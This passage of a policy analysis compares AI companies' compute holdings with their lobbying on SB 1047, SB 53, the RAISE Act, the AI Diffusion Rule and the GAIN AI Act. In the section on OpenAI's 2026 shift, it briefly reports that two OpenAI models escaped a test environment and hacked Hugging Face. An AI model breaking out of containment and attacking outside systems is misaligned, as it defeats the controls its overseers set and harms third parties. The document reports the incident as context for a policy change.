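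Anthropic's role can be read in two ways. It asked for a weaker bill and got one, which suggests it wasn't trying to burden competitors. But the remaining duties were close to what Anthropic already did voluntarily, and Amodei counted it as a benefit that the bill would bind companies that still had no safety protocol. A rule that costs its supporter little and other firms more fits Salop and Scheffman's model. However, by Anthropic's own account, Google and OpenAI also had such protocols. They stood to gain the same advantage, yet both opposed the bill.

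Meta objected on the grounds its exposure would suggest. In a June letter to Wiener, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued that the bill would deter innovation and discourage companies from releasing open models, according to Local News Matters. Google warned in its letter that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* attributes a similarly worded complaint to Meta.

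Microsoft also took a position. Local News Matters mentions a lengthy letter from Microsoft alongside those from Meta and Google, and KQED names Microsoft among the companies that lobbied against AI bills in Sacramento that year. Nvidia seems to have stayed out of it. The lists of supporters and opponents that the two committees published in April and June don't include Nvidia or Amazon, but they also omit Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all wrote letters, so the absence proves little. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill, though an association's letter doesn't show what any one member thought. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later warned that state AI laws in general would harm innovation and national security, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

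Elon Musk backed the bill on 26 August despite opposition from other AI companies. In a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he called it "a tough call" and wrote that California should probably pass the bill, and that he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years. He was then expanding xAI's chip fleet in Memphis, and the bill would have covered xAI's next models.

### Investors, start-ups and the barrier to entry

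Much of the loudest opposition came from investors and founders who owned few or no chips. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter from more than 130 founders saying that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The National Venture Capital Association (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill in September. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

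Some of the claims were exaggerated. The founders' letter suggested that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software, which Wiener disputed. The bill at that stage made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, not to fail to foresee misuse.

The more serious argument was that the bill would protect incumbents. The Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, wrote in March that it would limit competition. The association told both committees that the bill treated a model derived from an existing one more leniently than a new one, so fewer companies would build new models and the largest would become harder to displace. If this was right, the bill would have helped the largest developers, yet most of them also lobbied against it.

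Wiener replied that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have "zero new duties". The bill's spending thresholds support his claim. Its duties applied only to companies that spent $100 million on one training run, or $10 million on fine-tuning a model that someone else had spent $100 million to train, and few start-ups did either in 2024. Not all start-ups objected to the bill. Both committees listed Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, as a registered supporter.

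But the thresholds don't address every objection from small companies. A start-up may depend on a free model that Meta spent heavily to train. If fear of liability leads Meta not to release its next model, the start-up loses access to it, even though the start-up itself is far below the thresholds. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM founded to promote open AI, said the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them more reliant on proprietary ones. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* made the same argument on behalf of a coalition of trade groups. The bill could have hurt start-ups this way, but how much depends on whether Meta would have withheld its models, and the veto meant this was never tested.

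### The claim tested on SB 1047

The table compares each company's chip holdings, the position the bill's costs would predict, and the position the company took. Holdings are in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and include rented chips for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

| Company | Holdings | Predicted effect | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.36 | Loss | Against |
| Microsoft | About 1.3 | Loss | Against |
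| Meta | 0.83 | Loss, probably the largest | Against |
| Amazon | Over 0.4 | Loss | None known |
| OpenAI | 0.39 | Small loss | Against |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | Small loss | Qualified approval after amendments |
| xAI | 0.20 | Loss | Musk in favour |
| Nvidia | Little beyond unsold stock | Unclear | None known |
| Start-ups below the threshold | Little | Unclear | Many against, some in favour |

Of the six frontier developers with a known position on SB 1047, only the two with the least compute supported it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more compute meant more support for restrictions. The evidence is only suggestive, because this pattern would occur one time in 15 if support were spread among the six at random. Having less compute didn't reliably predict support either, since many companies and investors with little or no compute opposed the bill.

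The conditional claim, that large chip holders back rules whose costs fall on their rivals, predicts companies' positions better. It correctly predicts that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI would oppose a bill that imposed costs on them, but it is wrong about Anthropic and Musk. The four correct predictions are weak evidence for the claim, because anyone who assumed that companies oppose rules that cost them money would have made the same four. SB 1047 would not have mainly hurt the largest holders' rivals, so it can't show whether those holders would have supported a rule that did.

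Liability probably explains the companies' positions on SB 1047 better than their chip holdings do. The leading laboratories had already promised the White House that they would test their models, and the bill would have given those promises legal consequences. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told Local News Matters that "liability is alien to tech", and that this was what worried the companies. His account is consistent with the opposition of Google and OpenAI, whose existing protocols would otherwise have made the bill easy to comply with. It doesn't explain why Anthropic accepted and even praised the liability rules.

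### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but reserved most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. The law does not specify what the framework must require. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. Under the June 2024 text of SB 1047, the fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion could have reached $100 million.

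The later state laws also dropped SB 1047's proposed duties for cloud companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 1047 would have put obligations on developers, compute providers and auditors, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk.

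The revenue floor in SB 53 has become more important as compute has grown. Reflection AI, the kind of mid-sized challenger that was missing in 2024, could reach 10^26 FLOP in about nine weeks if it put all its rented chips on one run. Under SB 1047's original figures, that run would have given it the same duties as Google, unless the state had raised the compute threshold by then, as the bill allowed. Under SB 53, such a company with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish a short report on each model and notify the state of critical incidents, while the other duties apply only to its larger competitors.

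Anthropic supported SB 53 and was the only frontier developer the Assembly committee named on either side. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended, though the committee cautioned that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest changes to the bill.

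OpenAI lobbied against the bill. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote to Newsom about recognising federal and international safety frameworks as a way to comply with state law. He warned that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalled this warning a year later in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, by which time OpenAI was asking California to make the same law stricter.

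### OpenAI's change of course in 2026

In July 2026 Chris Lehane called OpenAI's new approach "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws until they amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the laws in California and New York and the newest one in Illinois, which requires independent audits. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* described the approach as a backup plan, adopted because the industry's preferred federal legislation was foundering in Washington. Even so, Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047, said he was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audits.

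In August, OpenAI went further and asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to tighten security throughout development. The month before, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" and needed "meaningful compute". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules would push costs onto smaller developers and could shield OpenAI from competition, but he also thought the protections might be necessary.

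On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills and called for mandatory national rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes what the four bills would do.

| Bill | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | A process for designating independent organisations that assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Registration and independence rules for AI auditors |
| SB 1119 | Age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots |
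| AB 1864 | Screening by companies that make synthetic DNA or the equipment for it |

As Lehane described them, none of the bills sets a compute threshold or limits access to chips, so the endorsements are weak evidence of OpenAI's position on compute restrictions. OpenAI may also have given up little by endorsing them. Lehane wrote that the bills were on their way to Newsom, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that Newsom had signed two of them the day before.

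OpenAI's national proposal is more directly relevant to the claim. The company asked Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and incident reports from "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, while exempting start-ups and small developers. The rules would depend on what a model can do, which addresses Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 and would make training compute less important as a legal test.

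Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act. For SB 53, that fairly describes OpenAI's view in 2026 but not its lobbying in 2025. He was more candid about the four new bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. He said OpenAI had changed its mind because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

There are other explanations. The laws had become much less burdensome, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act puts duties on cloud companies, and SB 53 has small fines and exempts low-revenue developers from most of its requirements. More states were also legislating, which made a common template attractive to a company that operates in all of them. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, noted that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political committee that wanted federal law to override the states, even while Lehane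 courted state legislators. OpenAI has consistently preferred a single set of national rules. Kwon wanted federal agencies to handle national security risks in 2024, and Lehane asked for the same in July 2026. But that preference doesn't explain why OpenAI asked a state in August for stricter duties than the state already had.

OpenAI's compute grew about four and a half times in 2025, so its move from opposition to support fits the claim that larger chip holdings predict support. But its models' capabilities, its security record and the bills also changed over the same period. Anthropic accepted a harsher bill in 2024, when it had about an eighth of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

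Monitoring is the only duty in these proposals that would itself use computing capacity, so large chip holdings would help most there. But the national rules OpenAI proposes would exempt the smallest developers, so any advantage would be over other frontier laboratories with less compute to spare. Anthropic and xAI fit that description at the end of 2025, but Google DeepMind, which had about as much compute as OpenAI, hardly did.

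## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule is a better test than SB 1047 of whether companies with a lot of compute will support a rule that hurts their rivals. The Commerce Department issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, and it let companies that already owned many chips build more abroad than companies that owned few. The department withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so every position on the rule was based on its expected effects.

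### Three tiers of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) measured chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The licence requirement covered chips that scored 4,800 or more, plus some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scores 4,992, just above the threshold, and its H100 scores about 15,800.

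The rule sorted countries into three groups, which people soon called tiers. Tier One was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and ten of the European Union's 27 members. Companies based in these countries could generally buy chips for use there without a licence, once they certified that they would not pass the chips on. Tier Three was China, Russia and the other countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau. BIS kept the existing near-ban on sales to these countries.

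Every other country was in Tier Two, where the new limits applied. These countries included Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia. The rules depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were located, so a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore fell under the rules for China.

### Buying chips in Tier Two

A buyer in Tier Two had four possible ways to get chips. The last column converts the limits to H100s at 15,800 TPP per chip, because the rule doesn't set them in H100s.

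| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | Any buyer based outside Tier Three | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | Buyers without approved status | 790 million TPP per country, in total, for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| National approved status | Approved companies, one country at a time | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
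| Universal approved status | Approved companies based in Tier One | 7% of the company's own computing power in any one Tier Two country, and 25% in all of them together | Depends on holdings |

The first route exempted up to 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, however many orders it placed, though people usually describe the limit as applying to each order. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) defines the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group couldn't multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Sales through distributors did not qualify, and exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. At the speeds assumed earlier, 1,700 H100s would take nearly five years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

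Officials would lean towards approving larger purchases under an ordinary licence until a country reached its cap, and would refuse them after that. A government could double its country's cap by promising the United States that it would protect the chips. Chips that went to companies with approved status would not count towards the cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

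A company with universal status needed only one approval to build data centres anywhere outside Tier Three, though it had to give 180 days' notice of each new site. It also had to vet its staff, account for its chips twice a year and meet FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest security standard for ordinary cloud services. An American company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

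### What 7% was worth

The allowance under universal status is simple to calculate:

chips allowed in one Tier Two country = 0.07 × chips the company owns

A company with one million chips could place 70,000 in Poland, and a company with 100,000 could place 7,000. Rented chips did not count towards the total.

Based on estimated holdings at the end of 2024, Google could have placed about 95,000 H100-equivalents in one Tier Two country, Microsoft 91,000, Meta 58,000, Amazon at least 28,000 and Oracle 21,000. These figures are slightly high because chips below the TPP threshold, such as some of Google's older ones, didn't count. Any company that owned more than about 714,000 H100-equivalents could put more chips in a Tier Two country than all of that country's unapproved buyers combined could get in three years. Only Google, Microsoft and Meta owned that many.

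The 25% limit partly offset this, because a company that used its full 7% in three countries had only 4% left for the rest of Tier Two. A company at its 7% limit in one country also had to install about 13 chips elsewhere before it could add another there.

Smaller companies could also avoid the 7% limit through national status, which BIS opened, with some restrictions, to companies from anywhere outside Tier Three. The limits for national status were the same for every company. At the end of 2025, a company with this status could have had 100,000 H100s in a country, which is more than 7% of the fleet for any owner with fewer than 1.4 million. But it needed a separate approval for each country, had to give BIS a list of its customers, and might have had to wait for an agreement between the two governments. The rule therefore favoured large American owners, but less than the 7% figure suggests,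 and a good part of their advantage was having less paperwork.

### Closed weights and open ones

The rule also restricted the export of some AI models' weights. Exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, and officials would normally refuse one if the recipient was based outside Tier One. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still keep their own weights at secure sites in Tier Two and sell access to their models from there.

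BIS exempted all published weights. It knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 FLOP, and it judged that, for the time being, the benefits to small research groups and businesses outweighed the risks. Developers could also fine-tune an open model without a licence if the fine-tuning used no more than a quarter of the final model's training compute or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, whichever was higher. To avoid penalising closed developers, BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open one. Each strong open release from Meta would therefore have exempted some of its competitors' older models.

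The rule also barred approved companies from training a model above the threshold outside Tier One, or renting out computing for such a run to a developer based outside Tier One, unless BIS agreed. They could rent chips to anyone outside Tier Three for running models. The cap of 50,000 H100s would have been enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, so the training restriction may have held back developers in Tier Two more than the caps did. The biggest clouds would have been the obvious place for an Indian or Emirati developer to rent a frontier-sized cluster, but they could not have rented one out for such a run without BIS's approval.

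### Who stood to gain

Nvidia would have lost sales in Tier Two countries. It could have sold many of the same chips in the United States while they were scarce, but the caps ran to the end of 2027, and nobody could be sure the shortage would last that long.

Google's and Microsoft's positions are hard to predict without knowing how many chips each planned to put in Tier Two. The rule gave them more room than smaller American cloud companies and excused them from applying country by country, but it also capped a business they wanted to expand. They should still have minded it less than a smaller cloud company such as Oracle. Oracle and Amazon would probably have been worse off under the rule. Meta had no cloud business and published its weights, so the rule would have made little difference to it.

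OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have gained from the rule. Both rent compute, and they would have paid less for it if the chips that couldn't go to Tier Two countries stayed in the United States. Developers based in Tier Two countries would also have found it harder to compete at the frontier. However, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to spend more on securing their model weights, while Meta would not.

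### Sellers and cloud companies

Nvidia opposed the whole rule in January. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", and accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition". He argued that it would do nothing for security, since it would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The gaming PC argument was weak, because BIS had extended an existing exemption so that chips not designed or marketed for data centres could go anywhere outside Tier Three without a licence.

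Oracle objected before the rule was published, arguing that it would give foreign markets to Chinese competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, complained that officials were rushing it out days before a change of president.

In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a post of 27 February, Microsoft asked the new administration to abolish the caps and stop treating friendly countries as second-tier, but to keep the security standards and the limits on how customers could use the chips. It also asked that the Commerce Department have enough resources to enforce the remaining rules.

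Microsoft objected even though it had favourable terms and, judging by its own figures, the caps were probably not about to stop it building. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, so the 50% limit was no obstacle. The rest was divided between Tier One and Tier Two countries. The post's main example is a $700 million expansion in Poland, less than 1% of the year's spending, though the limit applied to the whole fleet rather than to one year's budget.

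Microsoft complained that businesses in Tier Two countries had started to worry that they wouldn't be able to buy enough capacity in future. That matters to a business choosing a cloud provider for the next ten years, even if there is plenty of capacity today. Microsoft argued that these customers would leave for Chinese providers. If they did, Microsoft would gain little from a rule that raised costs for smaller American clouds.

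The argument depends on whether they could have done so. In 2025 Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, had few to spare for Poland or India because it was struggling to make enough for China, where companies were smuggling in American chips. Microsoft claimed only that China would gain "over time", which is more plausible but much harder to check.

Microsoft wanted to keep the rule's security standards and drop its caps. This would have removed a limit on Microsoft while keeping requirements that were harder for new competitors to meet. The big American cloud companies already met FedRAMP High for federal customers, while a new data-centre company in Riyadh or Warsaw would have had to start from nothing. The standards also had an obvious security purpose, and Microsoft defended them as a way of keeping chips from reaching China. Commercial interest and security were both reasons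 to take this position, so the post can't show which mattered more. Microsoft later backed another chip restriction, the GAIN AI Act.

Google made a similar but vaguer objection. In its March submission to the White House on a national AI plan, it warned against putting "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, according to Just Security. The American Action Forum lists Google and the US Chamber of Commerce among those who wanted export controls that left American businesses competitive. Both also wanted BIS to have more resources.

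Neither Meta nor Amazon has a known position on the rule, so they can't count for or against the claim that chip holdings predict a company's position. The Federal Register (2025) recorded 67 comments on the rule.

### OpenAI's submission to the White House

In the same round of submissions, OpenAI proposed on 13 March to keep the tiers and move more countries into the top one (Lehane, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), a country would qualify if it committed to "democratic AI principles" and used AI in ways that gave its citizens more freedom. OpenAI called this "commercial diplomacy".

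OpenAI's case was partly commercial. Its summary proposes looking at export policy through a "commercial growth lens", using two sales terms, the total market for a product and the part of it that a seller can reach. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the submission's view that controls should ensure that America is "winning diffusion", as well as keep technology from China.

The rule would not have stopped OpenAI from selling ChatGPT in Tier Two countries, because BIS put no new limits on access to models over the internet. Moving a country to Tier One would have made it much easier to build large data centres there, including ones for OpenAI's products. It would also have let more chips leave the United States, where OpenAI rented most of its compute. A company that cared only about cheap compute at home would have asked for the opposite, so OpenAI seems to have valued new markets more.

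Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #11*, noted that OpenAI's submission also proposed that other countries ban Chinese AI infrastructure and get looser chip limits in return. He called these proposals anticompetitive. On a less friendly reading of the submission, OpenAI wanted to shift the rule's burden from friendly countries to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which had embarrassed American laboratories in January with a strong, cheap open-weight model. This is close to the textbook case of raising a rival's costs, though American policy was already to keep Chinese telecom equipment out of allied networks for security reasons. OpenAI's views on chip exports later changed again.

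### Anthropic's case for the rule

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, "strongly supports" the rule. Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI by 2027 and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. It asked the administration to keep the rule in force while considering any changes, because Chinese companies were stockpiling chips before the May deadline.

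Some of Anthropic's evidence is about export controls on China in general. Anthropic argued that, with chips doubling in power every two years, countries stuck on older ones could face training costs ten times higher by 2027. The arithmetic is reasonable, since a tenfold gain takes almost seven years at that pace and the TPP threshold matches a chip from 2020. Anthropic also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, naming the chip embargo as his company's main constraint. But China had been under these controls since 2022, and the Diffusion Rule did not tighten them. It added a check on the countries that chips pass through on their way to China.

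The smuggling argument therefore bears most directly on the rule, but Anthropic's examples vary in strength. The best is a case in Singapore, a Tier Two country, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips bound for DeepSeek. Another involved 53,000 chips that a South Korean company had sent to China. They were worth $12 million, or about $230 each, when an H100 cost more than $20,000, so they can't have been the kind of AI chips at issue. South Korea was in Tier One anyway. The comment also mentions processors hidden in a fake pregnancy bump, which its footnote identifies as ordinary Intel desktop chips, and graphics chips packed with live lobsters. Nvidia publicly dismissed the last two examples as tall tales.

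The argument doesn't depend on the weak anecdotes, because there is better evidence that smuggling was widespread. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. A worldwide licence requirement would have made chips bought in Tier Two much easier for officials to trace.

Anthropic asked for three changes, summarised in its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). The first would have loosened the rule by letting Tier Two countries with secure data centres obtain more chips if they signed agreements with the United States to prevent smuggling. The second was more money for enforcement. The third would have lowered the limit for the small-order exemption, which Anthropic valued at about $40 million of chips, because it feared that smugglers would make repeated purchases just under the limit. The rule counted each buyer's purchases over the year,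 so smugglers would have needed many separate buyers. Moving 300,000 H100s this way in two years would have taken about 90 companies, each lying about who owned it and using its full allowance both years. Anthropic pointed out, however, that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries.

One passage in the comment helps Anthropic's critics. Anthropic argued that power equipment and AI chips were too scarce to build AI infrastructure both in America and overseas in the near term, and that the caps would ensure it was built "in America and by American firms". It presented this as national strategy, and compared it to the loss of solar panels and batteries to China. But Anthropic also rented nearly all its chips, and by its own account, supply limited what American laboratories could do. A rule that kept chips in America would have eased its biggest constraint. Nvidia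 accused the Biden administration of rigging the market, but a critic could use this passage to make the same charge against Anthropic.

Three points count against the cynical reading of Anthropic's comment. Any fall in rental prices would have benefited every American company renting compute, including OpenAI, which rented nearly twice as much as Anthropic at the time. Anthropic also asked the government to restrict exports of certain model weights, which would apply to Anthropic but not to developers who publish their weights. And it took the opposite side from Google, one of its main suppliers of chips. These points don't rule out self-interest, but they suggest that Anthropic wasn't only seeking an edge over its closest competitors.

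### Predictions and positions

The table uses estimated holdings at the end of 2024, in H100-equivalents.

| Company | Chips owned | Allowance in one Tier Two country at 7% | Predicted effect | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.36 million | 95,000 | Unclear | Wanted lighter burdens on American clouds |
| Microsoft | About 1.3 million | 91,000 | Unclear | Drop the caps, keep the security standards |
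| Meta | 830,000 | 58,000 | Little either way | None known |
| Amazon | Over 400,000 | Over 28,000 | Probable loss | None known |
| Oracle | About 300,000 | 21,000 | Probable loss | Against |
| OpenAI | Hardly any | Hardly any | Probable gain | Keep the tiers, with more countries in the top one |
| Anthropic | Hardly any | Hardly any | Probable gain | In favour, with tighter enforcement |
| Nvidia | Little beyond unsold stock | Not relevant | Loss | Against |

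The simple claim that more chips mean more support for restrictions again fits the evidence poorly. The two companies that wanted to keep the tiers owned almost no chips, and the three big chip owners with known positions all objected to at least part of the rule.

Who would bear the rule's costs predicts companies' positions better than chip holdings do. It gives a clear prediction for four companies with known positions, and all four predictions are correct. Two of those companies supported a restriction, a case that SB 1047 could not test. Microsoft and Google also objected less than Oracle and Nvidia did, as their better terms under the rule would suggest. But the popular version of the claim is about companies with plenty of compute. The prediction for the two largest holders was "unclear", and the companies that stood to gain rented their compute.

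The cost also doesn't fully explain the positions of those tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic were in nearly the same position, yet OpenAI wanted many more countries exempted and Anthropic wanted closer checks. Anthropic had also given qualified support to SB 1047, which would have imposed some costs on it. Its commercial interest could explain why it wanted closer checks but not why it supported that bill, while its stated worry about powerful AI explains both.

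### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) mainly objected that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia and Microsoft had made the same objections. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, told his staff not to enforce the rule, and the department promised a formal repeal and a later replacement.

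On the same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the use of American chips to train or run Chinese models, and how companies could spot attempts to divert shipments. Nvidia got what it had asked for. Microsoft was free of the caps but also lost the security standards it had wanted to keep. Anthropic, which had asked for no pause at all, lost the worldwide licence requirement it considered crucial against smuggling.

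## The GAIN AI Act and priority for American chip buyers

With the Diffusion Rule gone, Senators Jim Banks (Republican, Indiana) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat, Massachusetts) proposed a narrower restriction, the GAIN AI Act, on 2 September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under an American arms embargo. Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported it, although no hyperscaler is known to have fully supported SB 1047 or the Diffusion Rule. This makes the Act the best test so far of whether large chip owners will back a restriction that falls on others.

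### The queue for chips

Banks and Warren introduced a revised version as a separate bill on 6 November, with four more senators from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would require a licence to send an advanced chip to any buyer in a "country of concern", or to one elsewhere whose parent company was based in such a country. These countries were essentially the Diffusion Rule's Tier Three, including China.

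The bill covered data-centre chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, the Diffusion Rule's main threshold, as well as some less powerful chips. It also covered chips whose memory could move at least 1,400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under earlier controls. The chip's total processing performance is just under 2,400, but its memory can move about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so the bill covered it.

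To get a licence, the seller had to certify that:

- it had given public notice of the chips, allowed American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them, and given those buyers preference;
- it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip or a comparable one;
- it could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause such a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American buyers, in the next 12 months;
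- it was not offering foreign customers better prices or terms than American ones.

A sale to China could have stalled for six weeks, even if the American buyer then dropped out. The notice period was 15 business days, or three weeks, and an American buyer who came forward had another three weeks to take "material steps" towards a purchase. In the U.S. House of Representatives' companion bill, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the notice period was 15 calendar days.

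The backlog condition was stricter than the right of first refusal. The right of first refusal let an American buyer take particular chips, but a single backlogged American order for a chip could have stopped all sales of that chip to China. The bill counted an order as backlog if the seller couldn't fill it within "commercially standard" lead times. MacKenzie reports in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* that in late 2024 Nvidia's customers had booked its Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. Those orders would have counted as backlog, and stopped Nvidia from selling the chips to China, if the standard lead time were four months but not if it were a year.

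Warren said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that the measure would stop small businesses and start-ups from having to wait behind China's technology giants. But the bill did not give these smaller firms priority over larger American customers or authorise officials to choose between American buyers, so Nvidia could have served Microsoft first.

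### The exemption for trusted companies

The bill also loosened export controls. An American company could apply to become a "trusted United States person" and then send chips to any country outside the restricted group without an individual licence, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. The company had to guard the chips against smuggling, undergo a yearly audit or attestation, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. No entity based in a country of concern could own more than 10% of the company.

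The September amendment, printed in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), had no such exemption. It required a licence for exports to all countries except three groups of allies and partners, which did not include the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia. It also declared that officials should refuse licences for chips that scored 4,800 or more, which the November bill did not.

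While revising the measure in October, Banks said the changes had made it "stronger in a lot of ways", according to Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025). That is partly true for sales to China, because the revision extended the right of first refusal to sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The exemption changed the bill from a possible burden on American cloud companies into a benefit to them.

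### Was there a shortage?

Supporters argued that American laboratories needed more compute and should get it before their Chinese competitors. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, urged Senate leaders in September to keep the measure in the defence bill. MacKenzie described a later letter from former national security officials, including Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. He also quoted Jensen Huang telling investors that "everything's sold out".

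Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. Both statements could be true, but a company that has sold all its chips can't make more for China without taking factory capacity from someone else. This point appears in the September amendment's findings.

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argued in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that there was no chip shortage for the bill to fix. He cited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Howell called the bill protectionist because it also rationed weaker chips that earlier controls had allowed.

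He had a point about the bill's purpose. The right of first refusal would have kept chips from China only when American buyers wanted them, so in a glut it would have blocked very little, however dangerous the chips were. That is strange for a security measure, but it makes more sense if the aim is to stay ahead in a race for scarce compute. Howell's comparison with the Diffusion Rule is less fair, because the bill did not cap exports to friendly countries and its November version removed licence requirements for many shipments to them.

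Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) makes a more detailed case against the bill. Two of its objections are serious. A Chinese buyer who might lose the chips at the last minute would offer less for them or go elsewhere, and regulators could use hindsight to punish a seller for failing to foresee a backlog, even one that a supplier had caused. Brookings also objected that public notices would reveal impending deals to foreign chipmakers. That applies mostly to the September text, which required sellers to publish the price and quantity. The November bill explicitly let them keep prices, customers and delivery dates secret.

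David Sacks urged Senate Republicans in September to drop the measure. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration worried that it would undermine its strategy of selling American chips worldwide and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. Officials also reportedly told Banks that the bill would have little effect because the Commerce Department already controlled chip exports. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because the bill would have stopped the department from approving sales the administration wanted to make to China while American orders were overdue.

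### Who would have gained

Nvidia and AMD stood to lose sales to China, or at least to make them more slowly and on worse terms, and Chinese buyers stood to lose chips. American buyers would have benefited from going first, but by less than one might expect from the intensity of the dispute.

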